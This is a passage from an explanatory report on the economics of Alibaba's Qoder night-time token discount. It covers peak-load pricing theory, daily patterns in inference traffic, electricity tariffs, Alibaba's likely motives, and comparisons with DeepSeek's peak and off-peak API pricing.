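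The size of the Ultimate tier's discount also depends on the starting price. From 26 April, Qoder halved the tier's multiplier from 1.6x to 0.8x at all hours for individual subscribers using its coding tools. October's night rate of 0.4x was advertised as 80% off, but it was 50% below the April rate.

### Complaints about how fast Credits run out

Some users object to how quickly ordinary work uses up Credits. In a post on Qoder's user forum, *The current "Auto" (Smart Routing) model strategy in Qoder Pro*, a subscriber complained that Auto sent trivial questions to expensive models. According to the post, fixing a typo could take 5 to 10 Credits, and a developer working eight hours a day would use up a Pro plan in five to seven days, whereas usage on the rival editor Cursor would last a month for the same work. The subscriber asked for a cheaper automatic mode and for Qoder to show which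 model handled each request.

Qoder thanked the subscriber and replied that its team was already working to improve Auto's cost efficiency. It did not dispute the figures or promise either change.

The post is weak evidence of typical use. It still contains a placeholder for the subscriber's email address and instructions in Chinese for submitting the text, which suggests that an AI model drafted it. Its figures are still possible. Using 2,000 Credits in five to seven days means using 286 to 400 a day, or roughly 30 to 80 requests at 5 to 10 Credits each. If Auto's multiplier was 1.0x at the time, the later cut to 0.3x would make the same plan last about 17 to 23 days.

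Another forum post, *Offer "Flatrate Credits" (fast and slow) based plans instead of credit-time-based plans!*, goes further, claiming that experienced programmers use 2,000 Credits in a single day. By Qoder's estimates, that would take about 40 requests to the agent in its main application, or 170 to 290 agent requests in the code editor. A heavy user could plausibly make 40 requests in a day, but 170 or more is much less plausible. The poster compares Credits to the per-minute charges of early telephone and internet services and asks for flat-rate plans with fast and slow options.

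Alibaba Cloud's Chinese FAQ lists three reasons for higher-than-expected Credits use. Each agent request involves multiple model calls, users may refresh or retry conversations, and Experts mode runs several agents in parallel and typically uses about 75 Credits per request. Users can report abnormal loops caused by a system fault.

Both forum complaints are about programming rather than QoderWork's office tasks. A night rate would do little for a programmer in Beijing who asks questions while writing code during the day. That programmer would save more from a lower multiplier on Auto because it applies at every hour.

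## Why can AI computing be sold more cheaply at night?

A company that sells AI inference needs enough machines for its busiest hour, and it pays for them around the clock. When most of its customers are asleep, some of those machines sit idle, and running extra work on them costs little more than the electricity. By the 1950s, economists thinking about power stations had worked out how to price such a service. Their argument supports a night discount on AI only if traffic falls at night and the company has no better use for the idle machines.

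### What an idle machine costs

Inference runs on accelerators, specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, describes accelerator time as perishable, because a provider can't store an unused hour and sell it later. Providers also can't wait for a surge before adding capacity, because they first have to load the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) into the chips' memory. The weights often take up tens to hundreds of gigabytes and take seconds to minutes to load. Providers therefore keep enough copies of a model loaded for the busiest hour, plus a margin in case the forecast is wrong.

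Zhu simulates a week in a fleet of 512 accelerators, and the assumptions allow a rough estimate of what idleness costs. A chip with a model loaded draws 0.25 kilowatts when idle and 0.70 at full load, and electricity costs 6.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour. If the provider sells its spare capacity at a fixed half price, it earns $344,100 in the week. That is after electricity and penalties for poor service but before the cost of the chips, and it comes to $4.00 per chip per hour. Suppose the chips cost exactly that much, so that the provider breaks even:

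| Cost per hour | Idle chip | Busy chip |
|---|---|---|
| The chip itself | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Electricity | $0.016 | $0.046 |
| Total | $4.016 | $4.046 |

The busy hour costs less than 1% more than the idle one. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe Alibaba's costs. The $4.00 is a break-even assumption, not a market rent, and the table leaves out staff, buildings and cooling. Even if the chips cost half as much, a busy hour would cost only about 1.5% more than an idle one. Shutting down an idle chip saves only about 1.2 cents an hour, since a parked chip in the simulation still draws 0.06 kilowatts.

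Handling extra requests also costs a provider little, because a chip generates text for many requests at once, in a batch. To produce the next token, it reads the model from memory, and one reading serves every request in the batch. For Zhu's largest model, which runs on eight chips, each step takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per request. A step therefore takes 23.3 milliseconds with 33 requests and 33.3 milliseconds with 133. With four times as many requests, each step takes only 43% longer, so the same chips produce 2.8 times as much text in the same time. In quiet hours batches are partly empty, so a provider can add requests without adding machines.

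If users accept slower text generation, the provider can make the batches even larger. In the simulation, this raises a machine's output by 24% to 51%, depending on the model. QoderWork's night discount probably doesn't rely on this saving, because Qoder says the discount changes only the number of Credits.

### How far traffic falls at night

Chinese commentators on AI prices often assume that demand is low at night. 证券时报's *DeepSeek试水峰谷定价 算力精细化运营料成常态*, a comment on DeepSeek's peak prices, asserts that GPUs run at full load during office hours and that many stand idle at night and on weekends, but it gives no measurements.

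Alibaba researchers Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models over four months on Alibaba Cloud Model Studio, the company's platform for using AI models. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning. The swing was especially large for a model that completes code, which is relevant to Qoder because most of its users are programmers.

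Request counts may understate how busy machines are at night. For one mid-sized general model, the average answer was 18% shorter in the afternoon than at midnight, although the average input was 13% longer. Since models generate output one token at a time, a night-time request could keep a machine busy for longer. Requests are also lowest in the early morning, so machines may not be idle at 22:00, when Alibaba's discount begins.

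Zhu measures the daily swing in token volume using 30 days of hourly data from a public inference marketplace, downloaded on 1 November 2026. The busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the token volume of the quietest. A fleet just large enough for the busiest hour would have 62% of its capacity free in the quietest. It would use 69% of its capacity over the whole day, or 63% if the provider kept a 10% safety margin.

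The quiet hours depend on where the customers live. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examines 6.12 billion requests that 314,970 users sent to one platform between 11 April 2025 and 12 April 2026. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening in UTC, especially on weekdays. Those hours are about 20:00 to 08:00 in Beijing, almost exactly Alibaba's discount window. A company with this platform's customers would have good reason to charge full price during the Beijing night.

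A company with customers around the world may not have a quiet period at night. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests over four months on a marketplace with more than 4,000 computing nodes worldwide. It found no pronounced daily pattern in the number of requests and attributes this to the platform's global coverage. However, traffic fluctuated more from one second to the next late at night, so a provider might still need some spare capacity then.

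Some GPUs are also idle during the day because they are reserved for models that get few requests. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that 94.1% of 779 models on Alibaba's platform received only 1.35% of the requests. Because each model had its own GPUs, these rarely used models occupied 17.7% of a fleet of about 30,000 GPUs. The researchers let models share GPUs and switched between models while they were still generating answers. This reduced the number of GPUs used for the models in the trial deployment from 1,192 to 213.

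A night discount would not reduce that kind of waste, because hardly anyone wants those models at any hour. It makes more sense for a popular model such as Qwen3.7-Max, which needs many machines by day and could leave many of them free at night.

### Who should pay for the machines?

If all users paid only for the extra electricity, nobody would pay for the machines. The theory of peak-load pricing explains how to divide the cost of capacity between busy and quiet periods. The textbook chapter *Peak-load Pricing* credits the French economist Marcel Boiteux with pioneering it, and *Peak Loads and Efficient Pricing* (Steiner, 1957) solved a simplified case with two periods.

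Let *b* be the running cost of one unit of output, and β the cost of the capacity to produce it. If a company already has enough machines for the day, one more night user costs it only *b*. One more user in the busiest period forces it to buy another machine, at a cost of *b* + β. The standard result sets each price equal to the cost that an extra user causes:

Off-peak price = *b*

Peak price = *b* + β

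Night users therefore pay nothing towards the cost of the machines. Economists don't regard this as favouritism, because the company would have bought the same number of machines without night users.

*Mock Midterm Examination* (2003), a practice paper for a course on regulation, applies the rule to electricity. Each unit has a running cost of $2 and a capacity cost of $4. At a price of *p* dollars, day users buy 100 − *p* units and night users buy 50 − *p*. Under the rule, day users pay $6 per unit and buy 94 units, while night users pay $2 and buy 48. The company builds capacity for 94 units, about half of which stands idle at night.

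The same rule gives an extreme discount for the illustrative AI fleet. Each chip costs $96.39 a day, including the electricity it draws when idle. If QoderWork's 14 regular hours are all equally busy and daytime users pay this whole cost, an hour of full use would cost $6.91 by day and about 3 cents at night, a discount of more than 99%.

Alibaba's largest discount at launch was 80%, which would cut a day price of $6.91 to $1.38 at night. That is still about 47 times the running cost, so a company with idle machines could offer this discount and still recover some of its hardware costs.

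Zhu's model suggests why a seller would not cut its price to running cost. A lower price attracts more buyers but earns less from each. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable price for work that can wait is halfway between the normal price and the cost of running that work. With idle machines that cost is close to zero, so the most profitable price is about half the normal one.

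By this rule, Alibaba's 80% discount was too generous. But the rule assumes a seller with no close competitors, and in a competitive market Zhu's provider would charge only its cost. A discount deeper than half price could also be profitable if night users are unusually sensitive to price. Idle machines explain why Alibaba would offer a discount, but they explain its size only if one of these conditions holds.

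### When a discount moves the peak

The simple rule fails if the low price attracts so much work that night becomes the busier period. The practice paper's second case comes close to this. Night users now buy 90 − *p* units and capacity costs $8, so the rule gives prices of $10 by day and $2 at night. At those prices, day users buy 90 units and night users buy 88.

If the cost of capacity rises to $12, the rule gives a day price of $14, at which day users buy 86 units, but night users still want 88. The company would then have to buy more machines to serve night users, so they can't go on paying nothing for capacity. As the textbook chapter explains, the two prices must then make the day and night quantities equal. Here that happens at 87 units, with a day price of $13 and a night price of $3. Night users pay $1 of the $12 for capacity, and day users pay the other $11.

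Electricity companies ran into this problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Some countries set the night rate so low that many customers installed electric heating, and demand peaked on cold winter nights.

In the practice paper, day and night users are separate groups, but AI users can move a job from one period to the other, so the peak could shift more easily. Suppose a fleet needs 100 chips throughout QoderWork's regular hours and 38 throughout the night, roughly the ratio in Zhu's data. If users moved 26% of the daytime work, both periods would need 74 chips. The company gains from shifts up to that point, where it could do the same work with a quarter fewer chips. If users moved any more, the night would become the peak.

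A rush at the start of the discount is a more immediate danger, because the price drops for everyone at the same minute. This fleet would have 62 chips free at 22:00, and users would fill them all if they scheduled 4.4% of the day's work to run between 22:00 and 23:00. A provider could avoid the rush by starting the discount at different times for different users, or by queuing scheduled jobs and spreading them over the night.

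*AI Inference-Aware Optimal Power Flow* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulation of data centres on an American power grid. When requests could wait up to 12 hours, flexible work moved from the afternoon to the night, when electricity was cheap and GPUs were idle. Costs kept falling as the allowed wait grew, but long waits concentrated so much work in the few cheapest hours that the data centres' peak load was higher than with no waiting.

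### Selling by the clock or by the wait

Night is only a rough guide to when machines are free, so a provider can instead give a discount to anyone who agrees to wait. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a way to manage congestion. Requests that can wait are run later on spare machines, so they don't add to the delays that urgent requests cause at busy times. OpenAI, for example, charges half price for batches of work that may take up to 24 hours.

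*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) analyses a seller that doesn't know how urgent each buyer's work is. If the seller offers a fast, expensive service and a slow, cheap one, and the two differ enough in speed, buyers in a hurry choose the fast service and the rest choose the slow one. Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Auctions*, argue that a few fixed service levels are too coarse. They designed an auction in which users bid for faster service when demand exceeds capacity, along with software that bids for a user within a budget.

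Peak Valley Token sets the rate by time of day, regardless of urgency. Users pay the low rate for an urgent request at 23:00 and the full rate for a noon request that could have waited all day. The advantage of this simple scheme is that users know the price in advance and the provider doesn't have to run an auction or manage a separate queue.

A fixed discount may cost the provider little when demand follows a regular daily pattern. Zhu compared a fixed half-price offer for work that can wait with a flexible system that reset prices every 15 minutes and moved chips between models. On the five ordinary days of the simulated week, the flexible system earned only 2.5% more.

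On a day when a new model's launch doubled the load on the largest model, the system earned 38.4% more. Most of that gain came from moving chips, but the system also raised the price of deferrable work on that model from about half the normal price to 78% of it. A discount fixed by the clock can't respond this way, so if a launch fills the machines at 22:00, the provider still has to honour the low rate.

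### Other uses for the night

When a provider sells time on an idle machine, it gives up the most it could have earned from other work, which economists call the opportunity cost. If a chip in the illustrative fleet could earn $1 an hour on other work after electricity costs, the lowest sensible night price would be about $1.03 an hour instead of 3 cents.

Training new models is one alternative, though a nightly gap in demand suits some kinds of training better than others. A large training run usually occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, and a company could not easily free them for customers every morning. Reinforcement learning is more flexible. The model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training then strengthens whatever led to success. Producing rollouts is a form of inference, and *ROSE* (2026) presents a system for running them on the same GPUs that serve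 customers.

A provider can also fill quiet hours with other customers' batch jobs, or reassign the machines. *SageServe* (2025) forecasts traffic and adjusts the number of copies of each model in each region, while keeping some capacity for work that isn't urgent. On a week of production traffic with more than 10 million requests, it used 25% fewer GPU-hours. A cloud company could rent out the saved hours, so good forecasting leaves fewer machines idle at night and weakens the case for a discount.

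Foreign demand is the alternative most relevant to Alibaba. When it is 22:00 in Beijing in summer, it is 10:00 in New York. The machines behind Alibaba's model platform are spread over dozens of regions and zones, according to Xiang and colleagues' *ServeGen* study. If Alibaba can send American requests to machines that Chinese users have just stopped using, it could sell some of its night-time capacity at full price. A discount would then lose revenue unless it brought in customers who would not otherwise have come.

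Alibaba used the same discount hours for Chinese and international users. If international requests run on separate machines outside China, demand on those machines may not be low during the Beijing night. In that case, the idle-capacity argument would support the discount for Chinese users but not for international ones.

### Electricity is cheap at different hours

Electricity prices explain very little of the Peak Valley Token discount, although the name might suggest that it passes on cheap night-time electricity. Electricity is only a small part of the cost of inference, and its price no longer follows a simple pattern of expensive days and cheap nights.

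Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba has its headquarters, introduced a new electricity tariff for businesses on 1 July 2026, a week after the QoderWork discount began. Two provincial authorities had issued the official document, 浙发改价格〔2026〕112号, in late May (张, 2026, in the newspaper China Energy News). The tariff changed because of solar power. By the end of 2025 Zhejiang had 64.29 gigawatts of solar capacity, more than four times as much as five years earlier, and solar had overtaken coal as its largest source of generating capacity. Solar panels produce most around midday and nothing after sunset, when people come home and use more electricity.

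钛媒体's *Deepseek调价居然和电有关？* (2026) gives the new hours. Electricity is expensive from 16:00 to 23:00, with an even higher rate from 18:00 to 22:00 in summer and winter. The old morning peak has gone, and most daytime hours now have the standard rate. The five price levels stand in the ratio 2.05 : 1.85 : 1 : 0.4 : 0.2, so the highest is about ten times the lowest. Set beside QoderWork's hours, the tariff looks like this:

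| Beijing time | QoderWork at launch | Electricity in Zhejiang |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–16:00 | Regular rate | Standard or lower |
| 16:00–18:00 | Regular rate | High |
| 18:00–22:00 | Regular rate | High, highest in summer and winter |
| 22:00–23:00 | Discount | High |
| 23:00–08:00 | Discount | Standard or lower |

The discount hours only partly match the electricity price schedule. The first of the ten hours falls within the expensive period, and the other nine fall outside it. The first eight hours of the working day also fall outside it, but QoderWork users paid the regular rate then.

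The mismatch at midday is clearer in other provinces. Solarbe reported that in January 2026 Shandong's lowest rate applied from 11:00 to 14:00, while northern Hebei charged its highest from 17:00 to 19:00. Several provinces have dropped fixed hours for businesses that buy in the electricity market. Huanqiu reported that the market operator in Shaanxi, one of these provinces, expected the lowest prices around midday. A company that priced tokens by the cost of electricity might therefore offer its discount at lunchtime, when office workers are also using AI.

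Electricity prices would have little effect on the cost of inference in any case. State Grid's July 2026 price table for Henan, another province, lists a standard rate of 0.62 yuan per kilowatt-hour for large businesses with a 110-kilovolt connection, with a low of 0.36 yuan and a high of 1.13. A recent Nvidia chip draws about one kilowatt, according to 钛媒体, so its electricity would cost 0.62 yuan an hour at the standard rate, or about 9 US cents at seven yuan to the dollar. If the chip itself costs $4.00 an hour, as in the earlier example, electricity is about 2% of the total. If the chip cost half as much, and the power were doubled to allow for cooling and the rest of the server, the share would be about 8%.

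Moving an hour of work from Henan's highest rate to its lowest would save about 11 cents per chip, or 3% of the $4.00. If Zhejiang's wider ratios applied to the same standard rate, the saving would be about 16 cents, or 4%. Either saving would cover only a small part of an 80% discount.

钛媒体 argues that the timing of computing is essentially the timing of electricity, because every token takes power to produce. That may be true when a data centre can't get enough power, but then the limit on supply matters more than the price. Zhu simulates a day when the grid operator makes the provider cut its maximum power by 38% for two hours, while electricity costs 80 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at that price, a busy chip uses only 56 cents of electricity an hour. To stay within the limit, the provider cuts the work that can wait from 6.9 billion tokens in the previous two hours to 1.2 billion, and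 still serves its other users in full.

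## Was Alibaba filling idle machines or courting American users?

Beijing is 12 hours ahead of New York in summer, so any discount during the Chinese night also applies during the American day. The hours alone don't show whether Alibaba wanted to use machines that were idle during the Chinese night or to win users in the United States. Qoder lists the discount window in local time for eight groups of time zones. The last column below shows how much of a 09:00 to 17:00 working day falls within the window.

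| Place | Discount hours in summer | Working hours covered |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 22:00–08:00 | 0 of 8 |
| US West Coast | 07:00–17:00 | 8 of 8 |
| US East Coast | 10:00–20:00 | 7 of 8 |
| United Kingdom | 15:00–01:00 | 2 of 8 |
| Central Europe | 16:00–02:00 | 1 of 8 |
| India | 19:30–05:30 | 0 of 8 |

China doesn't change its clocks, so when American clocks go back an hour in winter, the discount runs from 09:00 to 19:00 on the East Coast and from 06:00 to 16:00 on the West Coast.

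Alibaba itself pointed out the overlap in a June post on X, telling users in the Americas that "off-peak covers most of your workday". Shen, who reported the post in the South China Morning Post, wrote that the timing "appears to be a calculated move to capture American users" and described the discount as a way to hook developers around the world and compete with rivals such as Zhipu and Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models. The article cites nobody inside Alibaba for this judgement, which is based on the discount's hours and the post.

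Qoder was just as direct in its July press release, saying that off-peak pricing "lands on the Western workday". It made the same claim for Europe, where the discount window covers only an hour or two of the usual working day.

Off-peak discounts normally reward customers for moving their work to quieter hours, but a programmer in New York can get 80% off at eleven in the morning without changing their schedule. Still, Alibaba could have chosen the hours to suit its machines in China and noticed the appeal to American users afterwards.

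### How short of computing power was Alibaba Cloud?

Alibaba's executives described a shortage before and after the discount began. On a November 2025 earnings call, chief executive Eddie Wu predicted that AI resources would stay in short supply for three years (Sun, 2025). He added that even GPUs three to five years old were running at full capacity.

In March 2026 Alibaba Cloud announced that it would raise prices on 18 April. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 19)* (2026) gives increases of 5% to 34% for AI computing and 30% for a file storage service. According to heise online's *Alibaba Cloud increases prices by up to 34 percent*, prices for high-end GPU machines rose by 25% to 34% and those for many other services by only 5%. Liao's *Alibaba Cloud Hikes AI Computing, Storage Prices by Up to 34%* reported that existing customers would pay the new prices when they renewed.

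The price notice cited rising hardware costs as well as global demand, so the increases are not a clean measure of scarcity. Token use is better evidence of demand. On Model Studio it grew sixfold in three months, doubling about every five weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*, which covered the March earnings call. Wu said in August that Alibaba Cloud could deliver a very large data centre in 100 days, but at the same growth rate, token use would rise about sevenfold in that time.

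Computing supply was still tight two months into the discount. In StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the August call, Wu predicted that demand for computing would continue to exceed supply. Xu Hong, the chief financial officer, attributed part of the cloud business's higher profit margin to its pricing power in a tight market.

Cloud sales kept accelerating as Alibaba added machines. Cloud revenue from outside customers was 40% higher than a year earlier in the March quarter and 45% higher in the June quarter, according to Alibaba, and 64% higher in the September quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth*. Alibaba spent 67.8 billion yuan on capital investment in the June quarter and 50.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 饶 (2026), *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

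In November Wu set a target of 30% to 45% for cloud growth in the next financial year. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) gives the earlier figure as 50% and reports that Alibaba may also lower its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity. *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (凤凰网, 2026) links the lower growth target to American chip export controls published on 16 November. Wu expects growth above 50% to return in the second half of 2028 as Alibaba uses more Chinese chips, according to *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (Yicai Global). The export controls came too late to explain a discount that began in June, but they make it more valuable to keep existing chips in use at night.

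### A shortage by day, spare machines by night

A shortage of machines doesn't rule out the idle-machine explanation, because a company can run short in the afternoon and still have spare machines overnight.

Wu's remark about full capacity is harder to reconcile with idle machines. If every GPU had been computing at full load around the clock, Alibaba would have had nothing to sell at night. But Wu may have meant that customers had rented all the machines, and rented machines can be idle. Alibaba's researchers had found thousands of GPUs allocated to models that received hardly any requests.

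In August, Xu expected better use of resources to raise margins further, which also implies that there was room for improvement. Xu said that AI servers typically recover their cost within three years and last for five. If a server takes exactly three years to pay for itself, night work that raised its net income by 10% would shorten that to about 33 months.

Alibaba's AI laboratory could probably also have used much of any night-time surplus, because computing was so scarce. The laboratory's training and inference contributed to the growth in cloud revenue, according to 饶.

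### Where do foreign users' requests run?

Machines that are idle at night in China can serve an American user only if that user's requests can reach them. Qoder's privacy policy of May 2026, which TermsHub (2026) reproduces, names a Singapore company, Bright Zenith, as the operator responsible for users' data. Ding Yu told 钛媒体 that the team had built a global deployment architecture from scratch before launching Qoder. Neither fact shows where the models run.

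Alibaba has a system for processing requests far from the user. On its Model Studio platform, customers choose a region to receive their requests and an area whose machines process them. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes*, customers of the Virginia region can choose between a United States area and a global one. A separate mode for mainland China uses the Beijing region. But these rules apply to companies that call the models directly, and it is unclear whether Qoder uses the same system or whether the global area includes machines in mainland China.

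If American requests run on machines that Chinese users have just stopped using, the two motives are compatible, because attracting American users is a way to fill the idle machines. The distance would matter little for an agent that works for an hour, since a request crosses the Pacific in a fraction of a second.

The machines wouldn't have to be in mainland China. Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, so a data centre there that serves Asian customers by day would also have spare capacity during the discount.

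If American requests run on machines in Virginia that mostly serve Americans, the discount covers the busiest hours there. Alibaba would then be cutting prices to attract customers, even if it called the discount off-peak.

### What Alibaba could gain from foreign programmers

Programmers are valuable customers for a company that sells tokens. A coding task can use 10 or even 100 times as many tokens as a typical chat, according to Cheng in *Alibaba Cloud lifts MaaS revenue with deeper focus on AI coding*. Alibaba Cloud reported in May that its revenue from tokens had grown 15-fold in the first five months of the year, and attributed the growth to agents.

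Its position in this market was weaker than that number suggests. The agent program OpenClaw became popular early in 2026, which sharply increased demand for models that could do long tasks. Cheng writes that Alibaba's flagship model benefited less than the GLM models from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) or the Kimi models from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had taken the lead in video models, so Alibaba Cloud concentrated on coding. It also began to judge its sales teams by the value of the tokens they sold instead of the volume.

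The Hangzhou newspaper 都市快报 reported in July that the research firm IDC put Qoder's share of China's AI coding market in 2025 at 47.6%, more than Zhipu, SenseTime, Tencent and Baidu combined. With almost half of the domestic market already, Alibaba had good reason to look for growth abroad.

It isn't obvious that the United States was the priority, though. When Qoder released its mobile app, it listed Canada, India and six places in East and Southeast Asia, but not the United States. Programmers mostly work at a computer, so this is only mild evidence against an American campaign.

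Alibaba also had steep revenue targets. Wu expected annual recurring revenue from AI models and applications (the current rate of repeat sales, scaled to a year) to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of 2026. By August it was above 16 billion. Alibaba kept the year-end target, so it had almost 14 billion left to add in about four months.

Because the monthly fee stays the same, a night discount helps with such a revenue target only if it attracts new subscribers or persuades existing ones to upgrade. If Alibaba counts Qoder subscriptions towards the target, closing 1% of the 14-billion gap would take about 86,000 new subscribers on the $20 Pro plan, at 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

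Alibaba's goal for 2030 is more than 100 billion US dollars a year in external cloud revenue, with a 20% margin. StatementDog's summary of the August call gives the figure as 100 billion yuan. That must be a mistake, because figures in the same transcript imply that external revenue was already running at about 140 billion yuan a year.

Alibaba was also willing to lose money on AI products while they grew. The division that includes its model laboratory, the Qwen app and Qianwen Office lost 10.5 billion yuan in the September quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, according to 饶. Alibaba attributed the increase in the loss partly to the Qwen app's inference costs. A discount that lost money would fit this pattern.

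### What the terms of the discount reveal

Qoder also halved the daytime price of Qwen3.7-Max for almost six weeks, which low use at night can't explain. Daytime requests need machines when Chinese demand is high, and the lower price reduced the saving from waiting until 22:00 by more than 60%. A company mainly trying to reduce daytime load would not have done that.

The sequence of discounts also looks more like marketing than load management. Each new Qwen3.8 model received an introductory offer, and Qwen3.7-Max lost its night rate in September even though people in China were still asleep during those hours. Part of this could have a technical cause, since Alibaba presumably loads a new model onto more machines as users move to it, so more of the spare capacity at night is on machines running that model. But that would not explain why the preview of Qwen3.8-Max was 90% off during the day.

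The discount on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is weak evidence that Alibaba was filling idle machines. Although Zhipu is a rival, Alibaba told analysts in August that its profit margins on other companies' models were similar to those on its own, so it still had a reason to attract programmers to Qoder with a cheap GLM-5.2.

In August, Qoder limited the night discount on Qwen3.8-Max to the international version. This is strong evidence that Alibaba was by then using the discount mainly to compete abroad, because a discount meant to move Chinese work out of daytime hours in China would have been aimed mainly at mainland users.

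The rules for Service Accounts suggest instead that Alibaba was filling idle machines. Qoder gives these automated accounts the same multipliers, but only from 01:00 to 07:00 Beijing time, when traffic on Alibaba's model platform is lowest. The shorter window leaves out the late evening and the start of the morning. Software can run at any hour, so if machines were equally idle throughout the night, Alibaba would gain from letting automated work fill all ten hours.

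Those six hours are 13:00 to 19:00 in New York and 10:00 to 16:00 in San Francisco during the summer. If the machines mainly served Americans, this would be one of the worst times to invite automated work. The window therefore suggests that the machines behind the international version are quiet during the Asian night, either because Asian customers share them or because many of Qoder's international users live in Asia. Qoder might also have wanted to limit how much its heaviest accounts could use at the low rate, but that would not explain its choice of hours.

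Human users get the discount for four more hours than Service Accounts do, and those hours matter a great deal to Americans. Someone working from 09:00 to 17:00 on the East Coast gets the low rate for seven hours, but would get it for only four under the Service Account window. On the West Coast, they get it for all eight hours instead of six.

Alibaba most likely had both motives, each shaping different parts of the offer. Spare capacity during the Asian night probably made the discount affordable, while competition for users better explains its size, its extension to the daytime and its focus on new models. Alibaba's own posts make clear that it was courting Americans. There is no proof that their work ran on machines Chinese users had left idle, and the Service Account window is only indirect evidence.

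## How do other AI companies charge by the hour?

DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, began cutting its prices at night in China almost sixteen months before Alibaba did. It later dropped the discount, then returned to time-based pricing in 2026 by charging more during the working day. Other companies reduce how much subscribers can use at busy times, or charge less to customers who are willing to wait for an answer.

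### DeepSeek's night discount of 2025

DeepSeek sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call a model directly, and charges by the token. On 26 February 2025, it began charging less for calls between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's general model V3 cost half the usual price in those hours and its reasoning model R1 cost a quarter. DeepSeek was struggling with a surge in demand at the time. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Slashes API Call Prices by Up to 75% During Off-Peak Hours* (2025), it wanted to encourage users to make full use of the quiet period.

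DeepSeek's off-peak hours suited Americans too. The News' *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%* gives them as 16:30 to 00:30 GMT, which was 08:30 to 16:30 in San Francisco that winter. A programmer there who worked from nine to five could use R1 at a quarter of its usual price for all but the last half-hour of the day. Alibaba advertised the same overlap more than a year later.

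The discount lasted just over six months. It ended at 16:00 UTC on 5 September 2025, half an hour before the next night's window would have opened, according to Blockchain.News' *DeepSeek AI Pricing Changes* (2025), which cites a post by DeepSeek. eWeek's *DeepSeek V3.1 Outperforms Popular R1 in Benchmarks* (2025) dates the new prices to 6 September because 16:00 UTC is midnight in Beijing. DeepSeek charged the same price at every hour for the next eleven months.

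### From a night discount to a daytime surcharge

On 29 June 2026, six days after the QoderWork discount began, DeepSeek told developers by email that it would introduce peak pricing in mid-July, together with the finished version of its V4 models. 第一财经 reported that prices would double from 09:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time every day, and stay the same at other hours. A million output tokens from V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, would cost 12 yuan at peak and 6 yuan otherwise.

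The 6-yuan price had been permanent for only a few weeks. In May, DeepSeek made a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent, which set off a price war among Chinese developers, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). Even at the planned peak rate, V4-Pro would have cost half its original list price.

A daytime surcharge and a nighttime discount can produce the same pair of prices, but the effect on existing customers depends on which price equals the old one. Under the June plan, the off-peak price equaled the old price, so existing customers would have paid the same as before if they moved every job out of the peak hours, and up to twice as much if they moved none.

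Some developers complained to 第一财经 that the hours were hard on Chinese users and favoured customers overseas. The hours did favour Americans, since the peak hours fell between 21:00 and 06:00 in New York, but they helped Europeans less, because the second peak period ran from 08:00 to 12:00 in Paris in summer, most of the working morning. Other developers thought DeepSeek would still be cheap at double the price and cared more about whether the finished V4 was any better. Several expected other Chinese companies to follow, and worried that small teams would have to spend time scheduling jobs.

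### August: higher prices at every hour

DeepSeek missed the mid-July date. It released the finished V4-Flash, the smaller model, on 31 July and V4-Pro on 12 August. A day later it published a new price list, to take effect at midnight on 17 August. The list kept the peak hours announced in June, as TechNode's *DeepSeek to introduce peak and off-peak pricing for its API* (2026) confirms, but changed the prices.

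In its release notice, DeepSeek (2026) emphasised that off-peak rates were 50% lower than peak rates. Both were well above the old price. The V4-Pro figures come from 千龙网's *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026), except for the June plan, which 第一财经 reported:

| Yuan per million tokens, V4-Pro | Old price | June plan, peak | August, off-peak | August, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input served from the cache | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
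| Other input | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Output | 6 | 12 | 13.5 | 27 |

Off-peak output in August cost more than peak output would have cost under the June plan. DeepSeek had made two changes at once. It raised the price of output 2.25-fold at every hour, then doubled it again for seven hours a day. If a customer generates a share *h* of its output during peak hours, its average price per million output tokens is

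13.5 × (1 + *h*) yuan

Even a customer who moves all work to off-peak hours pays 13.5 yuan. A customer whose software runs evenly around the clock generates 7/24 of its output at peak and pays 17.4 yuan on average, or 2.9 times the old price. Of that 11.4-yuan increase, 7.5 yuan comes from the general price rise and 3.9 yuan from the peak surcharge.

For long agent jobs, the cache price matters more than the output price. Take the invented agent from earlier, whose first prompt has 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step. Assume also that it writes 500 tokens per call and that the cache works perfectly, so the customer pays the full input price only for text the model has not seen before. On V4-Pro the job would cost:

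| | Old price | August, off-peak | August, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 calls | 0.20 yuan | 0.39 yuan | 0.79 yuan |
| 100 calls | 1.16 yuan | 3.12 yuan | 6.24 yuan |

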